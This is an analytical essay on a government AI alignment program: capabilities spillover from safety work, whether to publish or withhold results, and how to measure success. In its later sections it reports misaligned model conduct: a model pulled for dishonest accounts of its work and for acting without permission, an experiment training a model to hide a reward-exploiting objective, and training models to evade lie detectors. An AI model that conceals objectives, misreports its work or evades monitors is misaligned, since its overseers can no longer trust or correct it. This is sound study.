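A public laboratory that trained a hundred experimental models would learn a lot about training, and companies could use much of what it learned to build better products. Capabilities spillover is an advance in what AI can do that results from safety work. A large program would be very unlikely to avoid all spillover, so a government would need some idea of when it would outweigh the gain in safety.

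### How safety work reaches capabilities

Safety research can most directly make AI more capable by producing methods that make models more useful. If an AI agent gets each step of a task right 95 percent of the time, it will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only 36 percent of the time. If safety researchers raise its reliability to 99 percent per step, that figure rises to 82 percent. The agent is safer because it makes fewer mistakes, but it can also do jobs that nobody would have given it before.

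Understanding models better can also help engineers design better ones. If interpretability researchers discovered that half of a model's layers did almost nothing on most questions, engineers could skip those layers and run the model more cheaply.

Researchers take their knowledge with them when they leave. If a program trains 1,000 researchers and 10 percent of those remaining move to AI companies each year, about 410 will have left within five years. Some will join safety teams and may do more good there. But experience of running large experiments is just as valuable in capabilities research.

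A safety program's computers and software can also be used to make AI more capable. AI agents that search for ways to raise a model's honesty score could also search for ways to raise its mathematics score. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure. If so, a general tool for automating research would help capabilities more than safety, even if its builders intended it for safety.

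Political attention could do harm before the program produced any results. A government that announces a Manhattan Project for AI signals that it expects AI to determine which countries are powerful, and a rival may respond by funding capabilities research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes two ways a race hurts safety research. Developers move through each level of capability faster, so researchers have less time to study models at that level, and competition draws people and computing power away from safety.

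### The case of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known example of spillover. Developers use people's ratings to train a model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then use its predictions to train the chatbot. People like answers that are correct and clear as well as harmless, so the same training makes a model more useful and better behaved.

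Paul Christiano began working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI in 2017. He saw it as a first step toward supervising AI systems whose actions people could not easily judge. Geoffrey Irving, who later joined UK AISI, led the team that first applied it to OpenAI's language models, and Christiano then took over and made it nearly ready for products. OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January.

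That month, Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argued that researchers need to get a basic method working before they can study how it fails, and that harder proposals, such as debate between AI systems, use many of the same parts. He also thought companies would have adopted RLHF once it was worth money to them. Holding it back might even have been dangerous, he argued, because people would have underestimated what models could do until companies quickly caught up. He expected this to cancel most of the benefit of a delay.

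Christiano doubted that RLHF explained ChatGPT's success and gave more credit to its conversational design and easy access. OpenAI had sold two similar models shortly before, one trained on highly rated answers and the other with RLHF, and he thought the difference between them was modest. The comparison is imperfect, since OpenAI may also have changed other parts of the training.

A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* blamed RLHF for much more. The critic argued that ChatGPT, mostly because of RLHF, started a race between Google and Microsoft and had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. The critic's evidence included Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which was hostile to users and had apparently not been trained with RLHF. But the claim about Sydney's training was a guess, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained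 it badly.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less once they used the same units. The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent, a figure Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano put the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models at a few days.

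Another objection was that the work was useless if others would have done it anyway, and harmful if they would not. Christiano replied that doing something sooner has both good and bad effects, which have to be weighed against each other. He conceded that some of the good effects had come late. Methods such as debate needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected before they started working, so researchers could have waited.

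Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the main danger of superhuman AI is the power it would give people to create dangerous technologies, even if it never escaped their control. Alignment makes AI more attractive to customers and investors and more acceptable to governments, so in his view much alignment research hastens the danger, even when the researchers mean well.

All the estimates of RLHF's effect are guesses, and Christiano was judging his own career. They still suggest that one successful safety method could speed up AI capabilities by anywhere from days to months. A reviewer reading the proposal in 2017 could not have known where in that range RLHF would fall.

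### Measuring the overlap

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure systematically how much safety tests overlap with capability tests. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, standard sets of test questions in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. After putting the scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best separated the models. This "capabilities score" captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results.

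They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
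|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, used in research on supervising AI | The model answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would probably prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to trick it | −0.31 |
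| MACHIAVELLI | It does less harm and seeks less power in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity questions | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated strongly with models' general capabilities. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

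The formula researchers use to measure a safety property matters as much as the subject they study. A well-calibrated model, for example, is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. One measure of calibration had a correlation of 0.20 with the models' accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 because it also includes a quantity that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate.

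These results show how safety scores change as models become more capable. They do not measure spillover, which occurs when safety research makes models more capable. A technique that stops a particular model from repeating misconceptions might not improve its mathematics, even though more capable models usually do better on tests of both. A defense against jailbreaks would appear independent of capabilities by this measure, but might let a company release a powerful model sooner. A low correlation with capabilities also does not make a benchmark good, since random scores would have a low correlation too. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmark, though an alignment program would probably fund it heavily.

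Later measurements confirm that the overlap is common but can easily mislead. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and discarded eight benchmarks that gave unreliable rankings or could no longer separate the models. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with rankings on other tests of the same concept. On privacy and unsafe behavior, more capable models tended to do worse. The main findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

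One widely used bias test resembles a reasoning test. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that chooses John may be biased, or it may just reason badly.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend to act dangerously, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. The number of models compared can also affect the correlation. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that, among its first nine models, general knowledge correlated at 0.85 with the ability to recognize harmless behavior in records of AI agents' actions. Among 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. A government that screened projects by testing only a handful of models could therefore reject good projects and fund bad ones.

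### When is the exchange worth it?

A program can cause some spillover and still do more good than harm. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the underlying idea to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Differential technological development* quotes a later version of Bostrom's advice, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce the danger. *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, sets out the idea for policymakers.

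For an alignment program, the simplest version of the test is a subtraction:

net gain = months by which a needed safety result arrives sooner − months by which dangerous capabilities arrive sooner

Suppose a dangerous capability would arrive 24 months before the method for controlling it. If the program brings the method forward by 12 months and the capability forward by 3, the unprotected period shrinks by 9 months, to 15. The table changes one assumption at a time.

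| Situation | Safety sooner by | Danger sooner by | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as planned | 12 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| Companies would have made the same capability advance a month later | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| The safety result has only a 20 percent chance of working | 2.4 on average | 3 | −0.6 |
| A company would have found the safety result 2 months later | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| A rival government responds and speeds up capabilities by 10 more months | 12 | 13 | −1 |
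| Another essential safety result is still missing | 0 | 3 | −3 |

If the spillover is 3 months, the safety result is worth pursuing only if it has more than a 25 percent chance of both working and being adopted by companies. Alignment research often has a low chance of success, so this condition is harder to meet than it looks.

A program can achieve everything it promised and still leave people less safe, so it is easy to overlook a result that is still missing. Suppose a powerful system is safe only if developers can both detect its lies and correct its goals. Detecting lies a year earlier does not make the system safe if nobody can yet correct its goals, and the researchers working on correcting them now have three months less to do it. More money might not make up for the lost time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that today's tools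 limit how much research effort can be useful at once.

Diminishing returns can also determine whether extra computing power for safety research helps or hurts overall. In a scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), 20 times as much computing power makes learning in safety research only about 2.7 times as fast. By the same formula, doubling the computing power would make it about 21 percent faster. A 12-month safety project would then finish about two months early with the doubling and more than seven months early with the larger increase. Three months of spillover would outweigh the gain from doubling but not the gain from the larger increase. The scenario's numbers are illustrations, not estimates, and a larger program would probably cause more spillover.

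The test should count only capabilities that increase the danger. A more polite chatbot may earn its owner more money without being any better at hacking. But the extra revenue can pay for more powerful models later, so commercial gains sometimes count too.

### Is the program too small to matter?

Companies already spend so much on capabilities that an alignment program's accidental contribution might be negligible. Christiano made this argument about safety researchers in general, who were few and were not trying to make AI more capable. A model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) helps to estimate the size of that contribution. It assumes that half of all AI computing power goes to capabilities research and 5 percent to safety research, and that developers must quadruple their research computing to double the pace of progress.

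If a public program had as much computing power as all existing safety research, and a fifth of its work were equally useful for capabilities, it would add 2 percent to the computing power behind capabilities research and speed up that research by about 1 percent. In the model, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the program would shorten that by about five days.

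This calculation counts only the amount of research, so it leaves out the occasional idea that changes how everyone builds AI. Suppose a program funds 200 projects, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of producing an insight that brings dangerous capabilities forward by a year. There is an 82 percent chance that none of them does, but the average effect is still 2.4 months, many times the five days.

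There is some historical evidence for each side. Christiano points out that mainstream language researchers at Google developed the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and that first training it on large amounts of text had no connection to alignment. RLHF, however, came partly from alignment research. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes the idea that someone else would soon have found any valuable technique, arguing that few researchers worked at the cutting edge and that they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT.

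That objection has lost some of its force as companies' spending has grown, because companies are unlikely to overlook a simple way to improve their products for long. They could more easily overlook an unusual design that performs worse at first, and a public program has most reason to fund research on such designs. The scale of company spending is therefore a good reason not to worry much about routine experiments, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risks of a new kind of AI.

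### Rules for choosing projects

A large fund would tempt capabilities researchers to relabel their work as safety research. Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the causes of safetywashing, along with corporate publicity and the habit of treating anything by a well-known safety researcher as safety work. Reviewers would need rules that do not depend on what applicants call their projects.

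| Rule | What it would exclude |
|---|---|
| Do not fund what companies will probably do within two years | Most work on better human feedback, fewer factual errors and general reliability |
| Test each method on the same model before and after, and measure capabilities as well as safety | Results that come mainly from using a larger or newer model |
| Prefer failures that persist or get worse as models become more capable | Most work on moral knowledge, common misconceptions and exam-style questions |
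| Build tools for particular safety tasks | General research agents and software that makes all training cheaper |
| Do not train models more capable than those companies already have | Hammond's plan to study more powerful systems before the market produces them |

The before-and-after test would be the most informative. A method that raises a model's honesty score by 10 points and its mathematics score by 1 is a better candidate than one that raises both by 10. Researchers should repeat the test on several models, because Wang and colleagues' results changed so much with the sample. The benefits of interpretability are harder to score, so reviewers would have to ask how an engineer might use the findings to build a better model.

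Work on sycophancy, jailbreak resistance and removing dangerous knowledge from models would do well under these rules, as would a library of deliberately flawed models. The rule on tools would be harder to accept because it would exclude part of automated alignment research. A compromise would be to let agents work only on approved safety problems inside the program's own facility.

Project rules would do little about the other two routes, researchers leaving for companies and rivals becoming alarmed. Longer contracts could reduce the departures, and a government could avoid alarming rivals by dropping the Manhattan Project label and inviting foreign scientists to take part.

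Strict rules would also exclude some research that alignment needs. Christiano warned that a field that avoided everything useful might do no engineering, and then struggle to put its ideas into practice. Reviewers could make an exception if an applicant named a harder alignment method that depended on the work and explained why the work could not wait for companies to do it. Research on human feedback might have qualified in 2017, when few people outside alignment thought the approach was practical, but it would not qualify now, because companies have strong reasons to improve it themselves.

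## Should the program publish its results or keep them secret?

The economic case for public money depends on every developer being able to use the program's findings. But even a carefully chosen safety project may produce a result that also helps companies build more capable AI. If the program published a lie-detection method, for example, the least careful developer would get the method, and anything it revealed about building stronger models, at the same time as everyone else.

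In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes between openness about a project's safety techniques, its science and code, its systems' capabilities, and its goals. He considers it clearly good to share safety techniques, as long as this doesn't reveal too much about the other three. He is much more worried about sharing science and code. This condition is hard to meet in alignment research, because explaining how to make a model honest usually involves explaining how the model works.

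### The case for publishing

Bostrom suggests that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capabilities. A mathematics test will show that a model is bad at mathematics, but a model with a hidden flaw may behave well for months. Outside criticism should therefore improve safety research more than capabilities research. Suppose each team that independently examines a new method has a 10 percent chance of finding a serious flaw in it. Three teams inside a secret program would have a 27 percent chance of finding the flaw, while 30 teams around the world would have a 96 percent chance.

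Interpretability already needs this kind of checking. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behavior in a model. A third study found that both were partly right, but their methods were too different to compare directly. If the two teams had worked in separate classified programs, probably nobody would have noticed the conflict.

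Publication also helps with hiring. Bostrom notes that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because papers build their reputations, and that this matters most to talented young people. A public program that pays less than the companies can't easily give up this advantage.

Openness can build trust between countries. Developers who expect to share in the benefits of a rival's success have less reason to put speed ahead of safety, and foreign scientists can read a program's papers to see what it is working on. But Bostrom notes that a promise of openness is not credible if the project can reverse the policy. A founding treaty that required publication would reassure other governments more than a director's promise, though it would also make a dangerous result harder to withhold later.

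### The case for holding results back

Bostrom's main objection to openness is that it helps competitors catch up with the leader. Suppose a company has built a very powerful AI and needs six more months to install and test its safety controls. With a nine-month lead over its rivals, it can finish the work and still be ahead. If published research has cut the lead to three months, the company must skip some of the work or let a rival go first. A short lead also discourages safety measures that make a system slower.

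If the program publishes its test for deception, a developer can train a model to pass it without making the model honest in other situations. The program can publish how well its tests work, but it has to keep some of the questions secret.

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan considered this question for one field in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) and found no general answer. Interpretability work had contributed to very few capability gains, but they thought this might only be because it was not yet good enough to be useful. They recommended publishing low-risk work widely and sharing work that could greatly improve capabilities with a few trusted people first. In their view, a basic insight into how neural networks learn is riskier than a detection technique or another example of a known pattern.

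Readers of the essay disagreed about whether publishing would do more for safety or for capabilities. One argued that publishing would help safety proportionally more because far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities. Another replied that anyone who understood a network well enough to align it would also know how to improve it, much as quantum mechanics led to both reactors and bombs. A third quoted the view that interpretability tools, like cars and software libraries, improve through thousands of small changes by their users. On that view, letting everyone look inside their models would justify capabilities arriving six months sooner.

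If aligning a network and improving it require the same knowledge, secrecy will become more important as the program succeeds. A publication rule that suits today's weak interpretability tools might be dangerous for a tool that could explain a whole frontier model, so the program would have to revise the rule as its methods improved.

### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organizations, has tried keeping its research private. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

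MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI that people could understand from the start, and it could not predict what else such a theory might lead to. It gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic guards against rounding errors by calculating an upper and a lower limit instead of a single number, but it does not make computers any faster, so a safety theory like it would be harmless to publish. Probability theory cannot sort photographs of cats by itself, but researchers relied on it when they developed the machine learning that can. A safety theory of this second kind might speed up capabilities years later, in ways its discoverers had not imagined.

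The institute also had a psychological reason for secrecy. Its researchers had noticed that they avoided some ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether the ideas were dangerous. They reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where they could explore an idea first and decide later whether to publish it.

MIRI expected secrecy to make recruitment and fundraising harder and to reduce collaboration and outside feedback. The fundraising problems did not appear quickly. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported about $6.4 million in support that year, enough that the institute held no formal fundraiser, although more than two-thirds came from one funder, Open Philanthropy.

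Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in the same update that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether the team had carried it out poorly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Some of the staff left. In January 2024, the institute's new chief executive wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Malo, 2024) that the whole alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction.

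Secrecy may not have contributed to the failure, since most ambitious theories fail even when the work is published. But it made the failure harder to learn from. Outsiders who had not seen the technical details could not help Soares decide among his three explanations, and another group could spend years on the same idea without knowing that MIRI had given up on it.

MIRI also observed that its main fear mattered less if AGI was close. Companies would then probably build it with existing methods, and a new theory would have little time to change those methods. A government that starts a program because it expects powerful AI within a few years therefore has less reason to hide theoretical work than MIRI had in 2018, but more reason to be careful with findings that engineers could immediately apply to current models.

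### What secrecy costs a preparadigmatic field

MIRI defended its secrecy partly by comparing its work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered much about electricity and magnetism but could not put his intuitions into mathematics. It argued that other scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced the notebooks to a few equations. But the example also supports publishing, because Maxwell found the equations by studying Faraday's work, which he could not have done if Faraday had kept it secret. Faraday could not have planned to share it only with Maxwell, because he did not know in advance who would solve the problem.

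Secrecy within an alignment program would constantly risk keeping results from the teams that need them. Suppose the program has 50 teams, and one team's puzzling result is what another team needs, but nobody knows which. If all 50 can read one another's work, the right team will see it. If the program is divided for security into five groups of ten that share nothing, the chance that the right team is in the same group is 9 in 49, or 18 percent. Managers in a mature field could reduce the loss by sending each result to the people who obviously needed it. But alignment is preparadigmatic, so managers wouldn't know who needed a result, and the team that did might belong to a rival school of thought.

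The person best able to solve a problem may also work outside the program. A scientist with a classified problem in statistics can't describe it to a statistician who has no clearance, and may not even be allowed to say what the problem is for. Requiring clearances would shrink the pool of recruits as well. The Alignment Project attracted applicants from 42 countries, and a classified American or British laboratory could hire few of them.

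Small private groups are still useful for early ideas. MIRI was probably right that people think more boldly when nobody is watching. But a program can give a team a year of privacy without classifying the team's findings.

### Four rules for releasing results

The Centre for Future Generations proposes a European institution whose leaders would assign every research program to a lower or an upper security tier after a three-month trial period. Lower-tier programs would usually work openly with universities and companies, while upper-tier programs would have very limited outside collaboration. Secrecy is supposed to be the exception, and hiding information without a clear security reason could end a program. The weakness of this rule is that the leaders would choose the tier before the researchers have found anything.

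One option is to review finished papers before publication, as biologists have tried. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out the methods from studies that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, the board changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full that year. This approach lets reviewers judge an actual result, but by then the researchers, their students and the journals' referees already know it. The reversal also shows how much experts can differ over the same findings.

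An alignment program could tell AI developers about a newly discovered weakness in their models before publishing it. Computer security researchers often do this with software flaws, and Google's Project Zero normally gives companies 90 days to fix them. This approach works well when the developer can fix the problem quickly, but some alignment methods might require months of retraining.

Secrets tend to last because an official has to act to release them. Under American rules, most classified records of historical value automatically become public after 25 years unless an agency obtains an exemption. An alignment program would need a much shorter limit of 6 to 12 months, after which a result would become public unless someone gave written reasons for keeping it secret.

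### One finding under each rule

Suppose a team develops a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify answers that contradict what the model has represented as true. It catches 90 percent of planted lies. The team then finds that it also identifies confusing training examples, and that skipping them makes training a fifth cheaper. A company could then buy 25 percent more training for the same money. At the 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs that Bengio and colleagues reported, that gain equals about two months of growth in spending.

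| Rule | Who gets the lie detector | Who gets the cheaper training method |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Everyone, at once | Everyone, at once |
| Lower security tier | Partner universities and companies at once, everyone soon after | The same people, because the partners already know it |
| Upper security tier | Cleared staff, until the institution approves release | Cleared staff |
| Review before publication | Everyone, after perhaps three months | Nobody outside, until someone works it out |
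| Developers first | Selected companies at once, everyone after 90 days | The same companies, unless the program withholds it |
| Automatic declassification | Program staff, then everyone after 12 months | The same |

The tiers work worst for this finding. It began as ordinary interpretability research, so it would probably be in the lower tier, and the program could not undo its partners' knowledge of the cheaper training method. If cautious leaders had put all interpretability research in the upper tier, companies would not get the detector either.

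Reviewers could publish only the detector and withhold the part of the finding that improves capabilities. Engineers at AI companies would soon discover that part by trying the detector on their training data. But if that took them six months, developers would have the safety benefit for that long before the capability gain spread.

Giving the finding to selected developers first would put the detector to use quickly, and a longer lead might give those companies more time for safety work, as Bostrom hopes. They could also use the lead to train a bigger model. The program could make them promise not to use the cheaper training method, but it would have little way to check that they complied. Companies left out would complain that public money was helping their competitors, and foreign governments would have more reason to be suspicious.

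If the program kept the detector secret for 12 months, every model that companies trained during that time would lack it, and only the program's own staff could find any flaws in it.

The best treatment would give reviewers 30 days to separate the detector from the training method. The program would then publish the detector, keep some of its test questions private and withhold the training method for no more than a year. If nobody could separate the two, the reviewers would have to decide whether earlier lie detection was worth two months of faster capabilities. It probably would be if the detector worked on frontier models, but probably not if it had worked only on small models with planted lies. A company might also train a model until it stopped setting off the detector, which could teach the model to lie in ways the detector misses. The published paper should warn about this, because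 keeping quiet would not prevent a company from trying it.

### Who should decide

Leaving the decision to each laboratory would favor publication. If ten laboratories know a dangerous result and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmless, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will publish it. Some central judgment is therefore useful, but agencies are biased too. A security agency tends toward secrecy because its officials are blamed for leaks but rarely for discoveries that secrecy prevented. A science agency gets credit for papers and may not hear for years that one of them helped a weapons designer, so it tends to favor publication.

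Putting both agencies on a committee doesn't remove the problem, because the outcome depends on the voting rule. Suppose the program produces 1,000 results, of which 10 are dangerous. The security agency objects to 95 percent of the dangerous results and 40 percent of the harmless ones. The science agency objects to 50 percent of the dangerous results and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Each agency judges independently.

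| Voting rule | Dangerous results published | Harmless results withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Either agency can block publication | Fewer than 1 on average | About 426 |
| Both must agree to block it | About 5 | About 20 |

Under these invented but plausible numbers, giving each agency a veto blocks about five more dangerous papers and about 400 more harmless ones. That would be worthwhile if a single paper could cause a catastrophe, but it would do far more harm than good if most of the danger came from not understanding AI well enough.

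As a compromise, either agency could withhold a result for 90 days, but a longer delay would need the consent of an independent board. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over a government project's key decisions, such as training a new model. Congress could give final authority over publication to a similar board, which should include scientists from outside the program.

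In the European plan, the member countries' representatives would approve major releases. Major decisions would need a supermajority, with votes partly weighted by what each country pays. If releasing a result requires that supermajority, a few countries can keep it secret, perhaps to protect their own companies. For ordinary safety findings, the founding agreement should instead require a supermajority to withhold a result, which would let a few countries force its release. It should also make the board publish, every year, how many results it is withholding and for how long, so that outsiders can see whether withholding is becoming routine.

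## How would anyone know that the program was succeeding?

A board can count the papers a program publishes or withholds, but neither number measures whether AI is becoming safer. By contrast, the builders of the atomic bomb could tell they had succeeded when their test bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. The genome and fusion programs also had agreed measures of progress.

Alignment research has no clear point at which it has succeeded, because the failure that matters most may appear only in systems nobody has built yet. Tests on a model too weak to overpower its supervisors cannot establish what it would do if it were strong enough, and nobody can safely build a stronger one just to find out.

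A milder version of the problem has already occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI described a new model, built to work for long periods, that failed in ways its earlier tests had missed. The company stopped using the model internally and turned the failures into new tests, which is a good way to learn as long as people survive the failures.

A decade without a catastrophe would not prove much. If the risk of catastrophe over ten years were 1 percent without the program, a useless program would still have a 99 percent chance of ending without one. A government therefore has to judge the work by indirect signs. Two AI companies have already tried setting themselves goals with deadlines.

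### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike would lead it. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured.

The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person and run it on vast amounts of computing power. Other AI systems would help judge work that people found hard to check. The team would search automatically for bad behavior and for suspicious patterns inside the model. It would also train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods detected the worst kinds of misalignment.

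According to a footnote, solving the problem included convincing machine learning and safety researchers, with evidence and arguments, that it was solved. This standard is more demanding than a benchmark score because critics can reject a result for reasons the team did not foresee. But researchers who disagree about what alignment means are unlikely to accept the same evidence, and a company could be selective about whose opinion it sought.

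In its best-known result, from December 2023, the team used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4, which then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model but worse than it could have done if trained on correct answers. Wen and colleagues later gave their Claude agents the same kind of problem. OpenAI also set up a $10 million grant program for outside researchers.

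In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team, which had lasted a little over ten months, and moved its work into other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised 20 percent.

The pledge was weaker than it sounded because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, and that fixed amount would become a smaller part of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI doubled its computing power every year, the amount would equal only 2.5 percent of the total by July 2026. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept even this weaker pledge, because they knew neither the company's total nor how much the team used.

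The four years will end in July 2027. In November 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during model development, so it relied heavily on security and isolation. The original team had less than one year, so this doesn't show that four years was too short.

### Anthropic's target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued that people could not stop AI's progress but could steer it. He wanted Anthropic to be able to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027, according to *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025).

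Interpretability research was struggling at the time. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion. For practical jobs such as lie detection, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods.

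Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned intentions that a model does not put into words. It also investigates why models misbehaved in real incidents.

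This is practical progress, but working out why a model caused an incident is easier than detecting the problem beforehand. At the end of 2026, nobody can tell whether Amodei's target of detecting "most" problems has been met, because nobody knows the total number of problems in any commercial model. If Anthropic's researchers can detect 40 problems in a model, they have met the target if it has 60 and missed it badly if it has 400.

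A narrower goal was easier to judge because it had a deadline and a stated comparison. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to develop, by January 1, 2027, an in-house method of finding jailbreaks in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match everything found by the hundreds of outsiders the company pays to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on October 6, after comparing its automated system with several months of outside findings on its biological weapons safeguards. However, Anthropic judged its own work, and the goal concerned misuse by people, not alignment.

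### What a government could count

Possible milestones fall into five groups, and a program under pressure could game any of them.

| Milestone | Example | How to game it | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money, staff and computing power | Relabel existing staff, or promise a share of an unknown total | Publish what each team actually used |
| Publications | Papers and citations | Split one result into several papers and choose easy subjects | Count results that rival teams have reproduced |
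| Benchmark scores | A higher score for honesty | Train on similar questions, or switch to a larger model | Keep questions secret and test the same model before and after |
| Blind tests with a known answer | Finding a flaw that another team planted | Plant easy flaws, leak hints or report a flaw in every model | Let outsiders plant the flaws and include normal models |
| Adoption by developers | A company uses the method before each release | Adopt it in name only, or choose methods that help sales | Ask which decisions it has changed |

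Inputs are worth checking early, because a team that never receives its computing power can't fairly be judged on its results. But they don't measure the quality of the research. Publication counts aren't a much better measure, because the easiest subjects in the field produce the most papers.

Adoption is closer to what the public wants, since a method that no developer uses protects nobody. But companies adopted human feedback partly because it made chatbots more pleasant to use. Better evidence comes when a test result leads a company to give something up. In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse on alignment tests than the model before it. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks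 without asking permission.

The tests in that case were good enough to change a decision. They also show that alignment can get worse from one model to the next, so a program could pass a milestone one year and fail it the next without any mistake in its research.

### Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment

Blind tests are the most promising of the five because someone knows the right answer. In one that Anthropic published in March 2025, its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from reward models (the programs that rate a chatbot's answers during training) even when those scores were wrong.

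The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to avoid revealing its objective. The model also exploited biases that the second step had left out, which suggested that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

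Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with a model whose objective they did not know. Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data. They questioned the model, searched the data and used sparse autoencoders to look for revealing features, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

The experiment showed that people can sometimes uncover an objective that a model conceals, though they may need more than chat access to do it. But the three successful teams had an advantage because the training data included the documents about reward models. If a model developed a bad objective by accident, its training data might contain no such clue. The teams also knew there was something to find, and because they examined only one model, the experiment could not measure the rate of false alarms.

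Once the flawed model exists, other people and AI systems can try the same test. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent found the hidden objective in 13 percent of its attempts, and that combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 percent. A sponsor's note on Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* describes a similar challenge from the trading firm Jane Street, which offered a $50,000 prize for the best attempts to find secret triggers in three language models but was not sure that anyone could find them.

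### When the model knows it is a test

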